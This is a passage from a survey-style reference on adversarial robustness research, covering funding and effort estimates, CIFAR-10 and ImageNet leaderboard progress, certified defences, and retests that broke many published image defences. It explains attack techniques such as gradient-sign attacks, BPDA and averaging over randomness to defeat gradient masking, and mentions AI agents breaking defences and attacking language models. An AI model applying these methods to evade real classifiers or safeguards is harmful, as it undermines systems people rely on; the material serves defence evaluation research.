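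"State-of-the-art" means better than the alternatives, which often fail in this field, so a state-of-the-art defence could still be weak. Budget documents from the end of the programme still described current defences as brittle, and attributed this to weak testing and a focus on individual attack methods. Officials may have copied this text from year to year, so it is not strong evidence that GARD failed. But DARPA set numerical goals for the programme, and its public summary lists tools without giving scores against those goals. DARPA does not claim there that any defence recovered 95% of lost accuracy or held against a broad class of attacks.

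GARD aimed to produce a theory of why models are vulnerable, general defences, and a realistic way of testing them. DARPA delivered the third. The only public evidence on the second is an official's description, which does not indicate that the agency got the general defences it had asked for. The testing tools were probably still worth having. If careless evaluation was the main reason so many defences failed, as Schwinn and colleagues argue, a shared testbed and training material are a sensible response, though they help researchers more with recognising weak defences than with building strong ones.

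In March 2025, a year after the wind-down, the agency invited proposals for a new programme, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). GARD had been basic research and had explicitly excluded attacks on military systems, so a military successor would have made sense even if GARD had gone well. But the new programme does show that DARPA thought more work was needed.

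### Other funders

Open Philanthropy is the easiest funder to trace through papers, since it is credited on 120 papers in the conference tracker, about 5% of the safety papers there. If those credits were spread evenly across subjects, it would have supported about 15 of the tracker's 298 robustness papers. Even if all 120 were robustness papers, they would make up 40% of that total but less than 1% of the roughly 16,500 papers on the arXiv lists. Open Philanthropy may therefore have mattered a good deal for work on advanced AI models while funding almost none of the wider literature.

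Other public bodies have also funded robustness research. The US National Science Foundation supports university groups, and IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors in trained models. The European Union and the British government also fund work on secure AI. Many of these awards cover robustness along with other subjects, so adding them up would require deciding how much of each grant was for work on adversarial attacks. The documented sum of $33.3 million excludes these awards and is therefore too low as a total for the field.

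If a full-time researcher in the United States costs $200,000 a year, including overheads and equipment, the Maryland award of $775,000 a year paid for fewer than four people, in a project with six named investigators. On the same assumption, the whole of GARD, at $60 million to $110 million, paid for 300 to 550 person-years. Some of that time went into building software, so fewer person-years went into papers.

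The literature as a whole took much more work than GARD could have funded. If each paper took six months of work, the papers on the arXiv lists took about 8,250 person-years, and GARD could have paid for about 5% of that (425 person-years, the middle of its range). At the same rate, the 6,064 American articles on adversarial machine learning in ETO's database took about 3,000 person-years, of which GARD could have paid for about 14%. Both percentages double if researchers cost $100,000 a year.

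Most of the money must have come from elsewhere. At $200,000 a year, the 8,250 person-years would cost $1.65 billion. The true cost was probably lower, because many authors are graduate students and more than a quarter of the articles come from China, but even at $50,000 a year the total would be about $410 million. Much of this was presumably salaries and student stipends that universities, science ministries and companies were paying anyway, not robustness grants, and the researchers chose to spend their time on adversarial examples. This makes the effort hard to see in grant databases and means that funders had limited control over which attacks people studied.

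### How many people

The figure of six person-months per paper is a guess. To show how much the result depends on it, the estimates below, which are original to this reference, multiply five counts of papers by three, six and twelve person-months. The person-months include the time of all of a paper's authors.

| Papers counted | Number | Person-years at 3 months | At 6 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
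| Robustness papers at three leading conferences | 298 | 75 | 149 | 298 |
| The same, with red-teaming and safeguards | 783 | 196 | 392 | 783 |
| Defence papers on arXiv (estimated) | 4,100 | 1,025 | 2,050 | 4,100 |
| Carlini's list and its continuation | 16,503 | 4,126 | 8,252 | 16,503 |
| ETO's adversarial machine learning articles | 33,000 | 8,250 | 16,500 | 33,000 |

The main estimate for adversarial robustness is the fourth row, roughly 4,000 to 16,500 person-years.

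Three months is about what a student needs for a short project with a few hours of supervision, and twelve months is closer to the combined work of a small team. Individual papers can fall well outside this range, and the ones that take the most work raise the average considerably. If 95% of papers take six months and the other 5% take five years of combined work, as a large team's might, the average is 8.7 months. Using a typical figure of six months therefore probably understates the total.

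The other assumptions make less difference. If about 12% of all Waseda University's additions were misclassified, as in August 2026, removing them would lower the total by 2%. Some of Carlini's entries use adversarial examples for another purpose. If a quarter of the papers did so, and half the work on those were about something else, the total would fall by an eighth. The total also omits work that never became a paper. If one project in three ended without a preprint, the true effort would be 50% larger. Unpublished company work is not counted either.

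The choice of papers matters more than any of these corrections, because the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 100. The 298 conference papers represent at most about 300 person-years of work over eight years, which one mid-sized government programme could have funded.

The lists have grown by 2,200 to 2,900 papers a year, which at six person-months each is equivalent to 1,100 to 1,450 people working full time. The number of people involved is larger because most also do other work. If each paper has four authors and the average author appears on 1.5 to 2 such papers a year, the field has about 4,400 to 7,700 people, though both assumptions are guesses. The arXiv lists name each paper's authors, so a careful count is possible in principle, but it would be difficult because several people may share a name such as "Wei Zhang".

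Headcounts of AI safety staff are much lower. Those published between 2022 and 2025 range from a few hundred people to about a thousand for all of AI safety. The people who make these counts usually list organisations that describe their work as safety and estimate the staff of each. This method would miss a doctoral student in China who designs stickers to fool cameras, and most of the professors on the Maryland grant. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because adversarial robustness developed mostly within ordinary computer science, among people who would not call themselves safety researchers. A low safety headcount is therefore poor evidence that few people have worked on robustness, although it may be some evidence that few have worked on the robustness of the most capable models.

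## What image-classifier research gained on its standard test

No problem in adversarial robustness has had more attention than small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, so it is a good place to see what the research has achieved. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of ten things, such as a frog, a ship or a horse. Researchers train a network on 50,000 photographs and test it on 10,000 others, and the attacker may change every brightness value in a test image by up to 8/255 of the full range. An ordinarily trained network gets about 95% of the test images right without an attack and none right under attack. By 2024 the best defended network got 73.71% right under attack.

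### Training on the worst case

Almost all of that progress rests on adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its present form in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ 𝔼 [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every value in δ between −8/255 and 8/255

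Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and θ the network's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer f is, and 𝔼 is an average over the training images. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes the loss, and the trainer looks for the weights that minimize this worst loss.

In practice the two take turns. For each batch of images, the attack starts from a small random change and takes ten steps of the form

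δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L)), with α = 2/255

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each value moves by a full step, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Four steps are enough to move a value from its original to the edge of the budget, and the other six let the attack revise earlier changes. The network then learns from the altered image with the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration done this way takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

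Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Ten steps of the search find a harmful change to the image, but it may be far from the worst one, so a network can do well in training and still fail against a stronger attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Before 2020, each team usually chose the attack for testing its own defence, and a weak attack made a weak defence look strong. A defence that scored 60% in one paper could easily be weaker than one that scored 50% in another. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed most of that freedom with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradient and adjust their step size automatically. One searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The last tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the network's outputs, so it still works on a defence that only hides its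 gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started the same year, runs AutoAttack on every entry. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all the originally published robustness figures. Some entries' figures fell sharply, and one defence from 2020 has 93.79% clean accuracy on the leaderboard but 0.26% robust accuracy.

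Because the test is fixed, a designer can, even by accident, build a defence that resists its four attacks and little else. An adaptive attack would catch this, but the maintainers of RobustBench regard such attacks as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. Instead they restrict which models may enter. A network must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and not run an optimisation of its own while classifying. They also publish a "best known" figure, which they lower when somebody finds a better attack. One 2021 entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that edits a trained network, would have led the table with 75.28% but fell to 73.10%. For most entries the best known figure is the same as the standard test result, though this may only mean that nobody has tried very hard to find a better attack.

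### The best score in each year

For each year, the table gives the entry with the highest best-known robust accuracy in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. The leaderboard's only 2018 entry is Madry's, which was a preprint in 2017. WideResNet is a common type of image network, and the numbers after the name give its depth and width.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Images added to the training set |
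|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | WideResNet-A4 | Real |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated |

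Nobody set a record in 2022, and the leaderboard has no entries from after 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. They ran AutoAttack themselves and the model is not on the leaderboard, so the robust accuracy figure is a little less reliable.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy narrowed from 43 percentage points in 2017 to 25 in 2020 and 20 in 2024. The 2024 record recovers about 78% of the accuracy that an attack destroys in an ordinary network, which scores 94.78% without one. DARPA's GARD programme aimed for 70% in its second phase and 95% in its third, although it used larger images and other kinds of attack.

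Defended networks are still less accurate than undefended ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with undefended models. On average, the defended models were 12.0 points less accurate than the best undefended model, which reaches 99.50%, and 7.6 points less accurate than an undefended network of the same or a similar design. The gap to the best undefended model was smaller for the ten most robust models, at 5.9 points, but a company that chose the most robust classifier would still have to accept many more mistakes on ordinary images.

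ImageNet, with larger photographs and 1,000 classes, is a harder task, and researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel only half as much, by up to 4/255 of its range. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, cites 43% robust and 74% clean accuracy for DiffPure, a leading defence that cleans each picture with an image generator before classifying it. By mid-2024 the highest robust accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard was 59.56%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a network called Swin-L at 62.3% robust and 79.7% clean accuracy. The robust figure comes from a sample of 1,000 test images, so it could be off by three points either way.

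### Gains set against papers

The CIFAR-10 gains can be compared with counts of the literature from four dates. Carlini's list had more than 1,000 papers in November 2019, the RobustBench home page gave a total of more than 2,000 in late 2020, and Carlini spoke of over 9,000 in 2024. His list had 13,697 when it ended in September 2025.

| Interval | New papers (approximate) | Gain in robust accuracy | Points per 1,000 papers |
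|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to late 2019 | 1,000 | 15.5 | 15 |
| Late 2019 to late 2020 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Late 2020 to 2024 | 7,000 | 7.8 | 1 |
| 2024 to September 2025 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the last row included the result of Wu and colleagues, it would show a gain of 1.3 points, or about 0.3 points per 1,000 papers.

These ratios are very crude. Most of the papers could not have raised the score, because they were about attacks, text, poisoned data or something else. The 98 defended entries come from one software library and 67 papers, less than 2% of the roughly 4,100 defence papers estimated earlier. A team with a lot of computing power can also set a record that draws little on the thousands of other papers, and a paper written in one interval may contribute to a gain in the next.

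Points are also harder to gain near the top. If the highest achievable score is about 90%, as one estimate below suggests, the work up to late 2020 closed almost half of the distance from Madry's score to that ceiling, and the work from then to 2024 closed about a third of what remained. After 2020, when the literature was growing fastest, the share of the remaining distance closed per paper fell about fivefold, and the points gained per paper fell about tenfold.

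### New ideas, more images and more computing power

Many leaderboard entries use the same type of network, which helps separate the sources of the gain. Madry's WideResNet-34-10, trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, scored 44.04%. With better training methods and still no added images, the same type of network reached 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. Better methods alone therefore added about 14 points, almost half of the total gain from 2017 to 2024.

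Nearly all of those points came early. Across all networks, the best score without added images was 57.14% in October 2020 and is now 58.09%, so four years of new ideas for using the same 50,000 images added less than one point. The overall record rose by almost eight points in that time.

Entries for one large network, WideResNet-70-16, show what made the difference.

| Year | Images added to the training set | Robust accuracy |
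|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.14% |
| 2022 | None | 57.61% |
| 2020 | Real | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | 70.69% |

The two 2020 entries are the fairest comparison because they come from the same paper, and there the extra photographs added 8.7 points. The other teams also made smaller changes to their training methods. The 2023 team used half as many generated images as the best 2021 team and still scored 4.6 points higher, which suggests that the quality of the images matters at least as much as their number. Changes to the network's design helped much less. A 2023 redesign of WideResNet-70-16 added 0.4 points.

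Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Its robust accuracy was 56.9% when trained on the original images alone and 73.8% when nine-tenths of its training images were generated, both measured with a quicker and weaker attack than AutoAttack. They set their record by using a larger model and training it longer. Under AutoAttack, the basic model scored 71.31%, a larger one 72.17%, and the basic one with three times as much training 72.52%. The larger model with five times as much training reached 74.97%.

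On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also links strong results to larger networks. In the table by Reznik and colleagues, ResNet-101 (45 million weights) has 42.2% robust accuracy and Swin-L (197 million) has 62.3%. Both trained on attacked images with the same attack budget, but Swin-L also trained for longer and with a better recipe.

Much of the progress since 2020 was a by-product of research on capabilities. Training a defence on generated images was a good idea in its own right, but the generators came from people who wanted to make realistic pictures. The newest work continues to draw on image generators. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a generator's internal representation of a picture as an extra training signal, on top of up to 50 million generated images. Both clean and robust accuracy improved.

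### The scaling study and the human ceiling

If more images and larger networks produced the recent gains, perhaps more of both would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training hundreds of networks. They varied the number of weights (N, from 6 million to 316 million), the number of generated images (D, from 5 million to 100 million) and the quality of the images. Then they fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

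L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. In their version, B and E fall as the generated images become more like real ones.

According to the formula, earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing budget as the previous record holder to train a network with less than a third of the weights, and got 71.59% instead of 70.69%. With a larger budget they reached 73.71%, the current leaderboard record. That run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a large number for training on thumbnail-sized images.

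The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as the record run, which would occupy 25,000 leading AI chips for an estimated 3,000 years. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes the same kind of network and training, so a more efficient method would change the numbers.

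To find out why the curve should stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The people got about 64% of them right on average. If they also got right all 7,371 images that the network did, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

On some images, the attack not only fooled the network but also changed what the picture showed. A horse might become unrecognizable to people or look like a different animal. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid for this reason. On 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the record network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

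The human study had only three participants, all members of the research team. The images they saw were made to fool a network, and images designed to fool people might have fooled them more often. Still, two quite different methods gave about the same ceiling. It also makes sense that the problem would appear only now, because an attacker can beat an undefended network with a faint pattern that people ignore. A robust network ignores such patterns too, so the attack has to change the features that people use.

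Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks still don't see roughly as people do. They generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with the person on every image, but the similar scores show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

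### Certified robustness

A better attack could lower every score reported so far. Certified accuracy is a separate kind of gain, because later attacks cannot lower it unless the proof or the program that checks it contains a mistake. But certified accuracies are either much lower than these scores or apply only to much smaller perturbation budgets.

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the leaderboard has only one provably robust entry, a five-layer network from 2020. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half as many as Madry's network.

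Most other certificates limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each value. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit, or radius, for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.14. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 would give a total of 1.74, about 12 times that limit.

One way to get such a certificate is to build a network whose outputs change only slowly as the image changes. Suppose that no label's score can change by more than K times the distance the image moves, and that the top label leads the runner-up by m. An attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up's, so the top label can't change unless the image moves at least m/(2K). With K = 1 and a lead of 0.4, that distance is 0.2. *LipShiFT* (2025) compares several CIFAR-10 networks of this general kind, with clean accuracy from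 71.8% to 78.5%. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 36/255, which is an upper limit on their certified accuracy at that radius, runs from 65.0% to 71.3%.

For ImageNet, the leading approach to guaranteeing a classifier's answer is to classify many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and take the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get that label, the answer cannot change within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the radius is about 0.5. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

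Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 this way in 2019. By 2022, according to the FAR.AI essay, a method called DensePure certified 77.8% at that radius and 54.6% at radius 1.5, with 84% accuracy on unaltered images. (The essay prints the radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, apparently a units error.) That is a large gain in three years, and new attacks cannot reduce certified accuracy. But a change of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each value by only a third of one brightness step. At 1.5, which the essay describes as still invisible to people, DensePure's certified accuracy was lower than the 62% that AlexNet achieved on unaltered images in 2012.

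### "Very limited progress"

Carlini used the CIFAR-10 record as a warning when he spoke to researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he argued that his own field had every advantage. Its objective was exact, which was to give the image its original label, and testing was nearly automatic, since anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can attack it the same way. He said he could judge a new image defence in two days. Yet he said the field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and "made very limited progress on this one small problem".

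His evidence was a plot of the best CIFAR-10 scores over time. In 2020 the scores seemed to lie on a line that would reach about 90% by 2024, but then they flattened. The best score in early 2024 was 71.07%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query*, a prompt asking a language model to extract the best defence of each year. It had risen 5 points since 2020, compared with 22 in the three years before that. The later record of 73.71% is still far below 90%.

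Robust accuracy rose from zero to almost three-quarters over the decade, so "very limited" seems too harsh for the whole period. It is a fair description of the years after 2020, when most of the papers appeared, and particularly of the new defence ideas from those years. FAR.AI reached a similar verdict in its 2023 essay, which described adversarial robustness as an area that had received a lot of attention, with "only modest progress".

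Carlini suggested one explanation, that the problem may have been too hard. The attacker knows everything about the network, can change every pixel, and needs only one altered version of the image that fools the network. Few real attackers have all of these advantages. The scaling study partly supports this explanation, because it suggests that a perfect score is impossible. Carlini told his audience that any five-year-old could solve the problem, but adults failed on about a tenth of the altered images.

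Unfair test images could explain a little more than a third of the record network's failures. The network fails on 26.3% of the images under attack, and people would fail on about 9.5% of the same images. The other 17 points are images that people can still recognise and the network cannot. The gap stays about the same when the invalid images are removed, with accuracy of 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for people.

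## Image defences that failed when others retested them

Few published defences are on the RobustBench leaderboard, and for most of the others the only robustness figure is the one their designers measured. The best check on such a figure is a retest, in which other researchers attack the defence under the threat model its designers chose. Since 2017, researchers have retested about forty image defences by hand. Two held up, and most of the others added little or no robustness.

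### Detectors and conference papers, 2017 and 2018

Early defences tried to label altered images correctly, and most failed. Some researchers then tried to detect and reject altered images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this idea. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

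One detector was a network trained with an extra label for altered images. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker targeted it, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only 10%. Another detector relied on the border pixels of digit images, which are almost always exactly zero. Ordinary attacks change those pixels slightly, which makes the altered images detectable, but this difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak detectors were not much harder to beat than their individual parts.

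Athalye and colleagues retested every defence accepted at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical proof. Of the nine that qualified, six failed completely and one failed partly. The two that held were Madry's adversarial training and a variant of it. The variant's designers had claimed only about 16% accuracy.

### How a defence hides the gradient

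The seven defences that failed had the same fault. Attackers usually find a harmful change to an image by following the model's gradient, and these defences made the gradient useless without removing the harmful changes.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Both 0.54 and 0.541 become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attack that relies on the gradient has no direction to follow, and the defence looks robust. But the usual limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change the value by 0.031. Raising 0.54 to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, so the classifier sees a change of 0.1, more than the attacker could have made without the defence.

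To get past such a step, Athalye and colleagues run the image through the real defence but calculate the gradient as if the step had left the image alone. With g for the rounding step and f for the classifier:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works when g(x) stays close to x. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

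Randomness also hides the gradient, because the best change for one random draw may be useless for the next. One of the nine defences resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said an attack over more of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell to 0%.

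A long chain of computation can also make the gradient vanish or explode. PixelDefend used an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 46% to 9% when the retesters replaced the cleaning step with their approximation.

Combining a defence that hides the gradient with adversarial training can make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a string of ones and zeros, reportedly kept 80% accuracy under attack when its designers added adversarial training. In the retest it kept 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained on weak attacks, so it never learned to resist strong ones.

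Athalye and colleagues list signs that a gradient is misleading. A one-step attack may do better than a many-step one, or an attacker who cannot see the network's weights may do better than one who can. Random changes may fool a network that the gradient attack could not. Accuracy may stay above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit. Gradients can mislead without an obvious cause such as rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in networks whose every step has an ordinary gradient.

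### Why designers' own tests missed it

A failed attack looks the same whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. A designer who sees the standard attacks fail can publish that result and has little reason to keep looking for a better attack.

Defences kept failing even after their designers adopted better tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no designers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea, and got past all of them. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the attack worked, and in the other they did not reply.

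Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke someone else's, without adapting it. Others had stopped their attacks too soon. k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, which is meant to destroy the gradient that attacks follow. Its designers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image to smooth out the jumps this design creates, and the accuracy of the adversarially trained version under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

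A detector called The Odds are Odd added noise to each image and checked how the network's scores changed. Standard attacks either make the network unusually confident or only just fool it, and the detector could recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. After they also made the images resistant to noise, the detector caught none of them, whereas it had caught 71.4% of altered images in its designers' tests.

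Defences that adjust the picture or the network for each input are especially hard to test, because the adjustment is a long calculation. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, and all nine scored lower than their designers had reported. One fell from 51.02% accuracy under attack to 3.7%, although it took 518 times as long as the underlying network to classify a picture. The best result for a network with no other defence was 33.7%, far below what adversarial training achieves.

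Four of the nine defences came within ten points of their reported accuracy. All four were add-ons to networks that were already robust, and each network was slightly more robust without its add-on.

### Sabre and the newest retests

In 2024, Alec Diallo and Paul Patras published Sabre, which filters each image before classifying it, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences. They reported accuracy of around 90% under attack, including about 92% on digits when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to half the brightness range. The 92% figure is impossible, since such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. Carlini reported in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that GPT-4 identified the problem when given a screenshot of the paper and a checklist for evaluating defences.

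The cause was a bug in the test code. The designers had applied BPDA to a filter that already had a usable gradient, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. After Carlini fixed the bug by changing one line, accuracy on digits fell below 5%, then to 0% with more attack steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

The designers released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them. Two of the new versions rounded the input, a step the original paper did not describe. In the final version, the designers' own attack raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the attack by putting a minus sign in front of the step size. This brought accuracy down to 4%, less than random guessing would achieve. The designers replied that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image. They had left designing an attack specifically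 for Sabre to future work.

A more careful defence, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's "ensemble everything everywhere", failed in the same year. It classifies noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers from several layers of the network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 62% on CIFAR-10, and its gradients produced recognisable shapes, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a simplified copy that averaged the answers, then used the altered images on the real defence. When they ran longer attacks and averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 11%.

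Fort found a bug in the first version of this retest that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, so that version's numbers were wrong. The corrected attack still defeated most of the defence.

The most active recent dispute concerns diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure, which add noise to a picture and then clean it with an image generator. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), other researchers defeated DiffPure and proposed an improved method, but tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that earlier tests overestimated how much robustness purifiers add.

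Purifiers remain difficult to judge. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) explains that computing an exact gradient needs a great deal of memory and that the noise makes results unstable. BPDA is a poor substitute for the exact gradient because a purifier considerably changes even an unaltered picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found BPDA much less effective against purifiers than against simple filters, so surviving it is only weak evidence that a purifier is robust.

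Some designers still present hidden gradients as an advantage. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes part of its method's robustness to operations that stop the gradient from reaching the attacker. Attacks designed around a defence also still work against older defences such as JPEG compression. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences on images of web shops meant for AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. The test used only 60 pages, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%.

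### AI agents as retesters

Expert retests are slow, and researchers have wondered whether AI agents could do them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, ICML 2025) is a benchmark that gives an agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images to alter. The agent succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its normal level.

To collect the defences, the team searched 612,495 arXiv papers and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, including 1,652 that might propose defences. It kept the 211 that were definitely defences, had public code and differed enough from one another. The team spent a few hours on each and got the code from only 46 papers to run, which yielded 51 implementations. Outdated software was a common cause of failure, so the failures are weak evidence that the ideas were unsound.

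The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 of them running in a usable form and obtained a usable gradient for 22. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, because they kept calling functions it lacked. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 18 of 24 tidied-up versions of known defences, written for teaching. The 40 surviving defences are therefore better evidence about the agents of early 2025 than about robustness. Newer agents would probably break more, because *Claudini* (2026) reports agent-designed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods.

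### Discounting the defence papers

Multiplying the number of defence papers by the share of defences that held up in retests gives a rough estimate of how much of the defence literature has lasted. The earlier estimate of 4,100 defence papers on Carlini's list includes work on poisoned data and jailbreaks, which these retests did not cover, so the calculation below also uses the narrower set of 1,652 papers from the AutoAdvExBench search. Some papers in that set are not really about defences.

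| Retest | Held up | Share | Out of 4,100 papers | Out of 1,652 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 0 of 13 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Four retests by hand, combined | 2 of 41 | 5% | 200 | 80 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 2 of 9 | 22% | 910 | 370 |
| AutoAttack | 36 of 49 | 73% | 3,010 | 1,210 |
| AutoAdvExBench | 40 of 51 | 78% | 3,220 | 1,300 |

The combined row includes the two hand retests listed separately, plus the 2017 detectors and the 2022 test-time defences. A detector that helped only slightly counts as a failure. The AutoAttack row comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), where 13 of 49 results fell by more than ten points. The other 36 count as having held up.

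Between zero and about 3,200 of the 4,100 papers were therefore on defences that held up. Those papers account for between zero and 1,600 of the roughly 2,050 person-years estimated earlier for all 4,100.

Much of the spread in these rates comes from what counts as holding up. AutoAttack can miss hidden gradients, as it did with "ensemble everything everywhere". A defence may also score within ten points of its original claim entirely because of the underlying network, as with the four add-ons that Croce's team tested. The two high rates are therefore best read as upper limits on the share of defences that added robustness. The problem with the low rates is how the retesters chose which defences to test.

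### Who chooses the targets

None of these samples is random. Sabre and "ensemble everything everywhere" attracted attention because they made bold claims. A researcher who fails to break a defence has little to publish, so unsuccessful attempts may never appear. Both effects make defences look weaker than they are.

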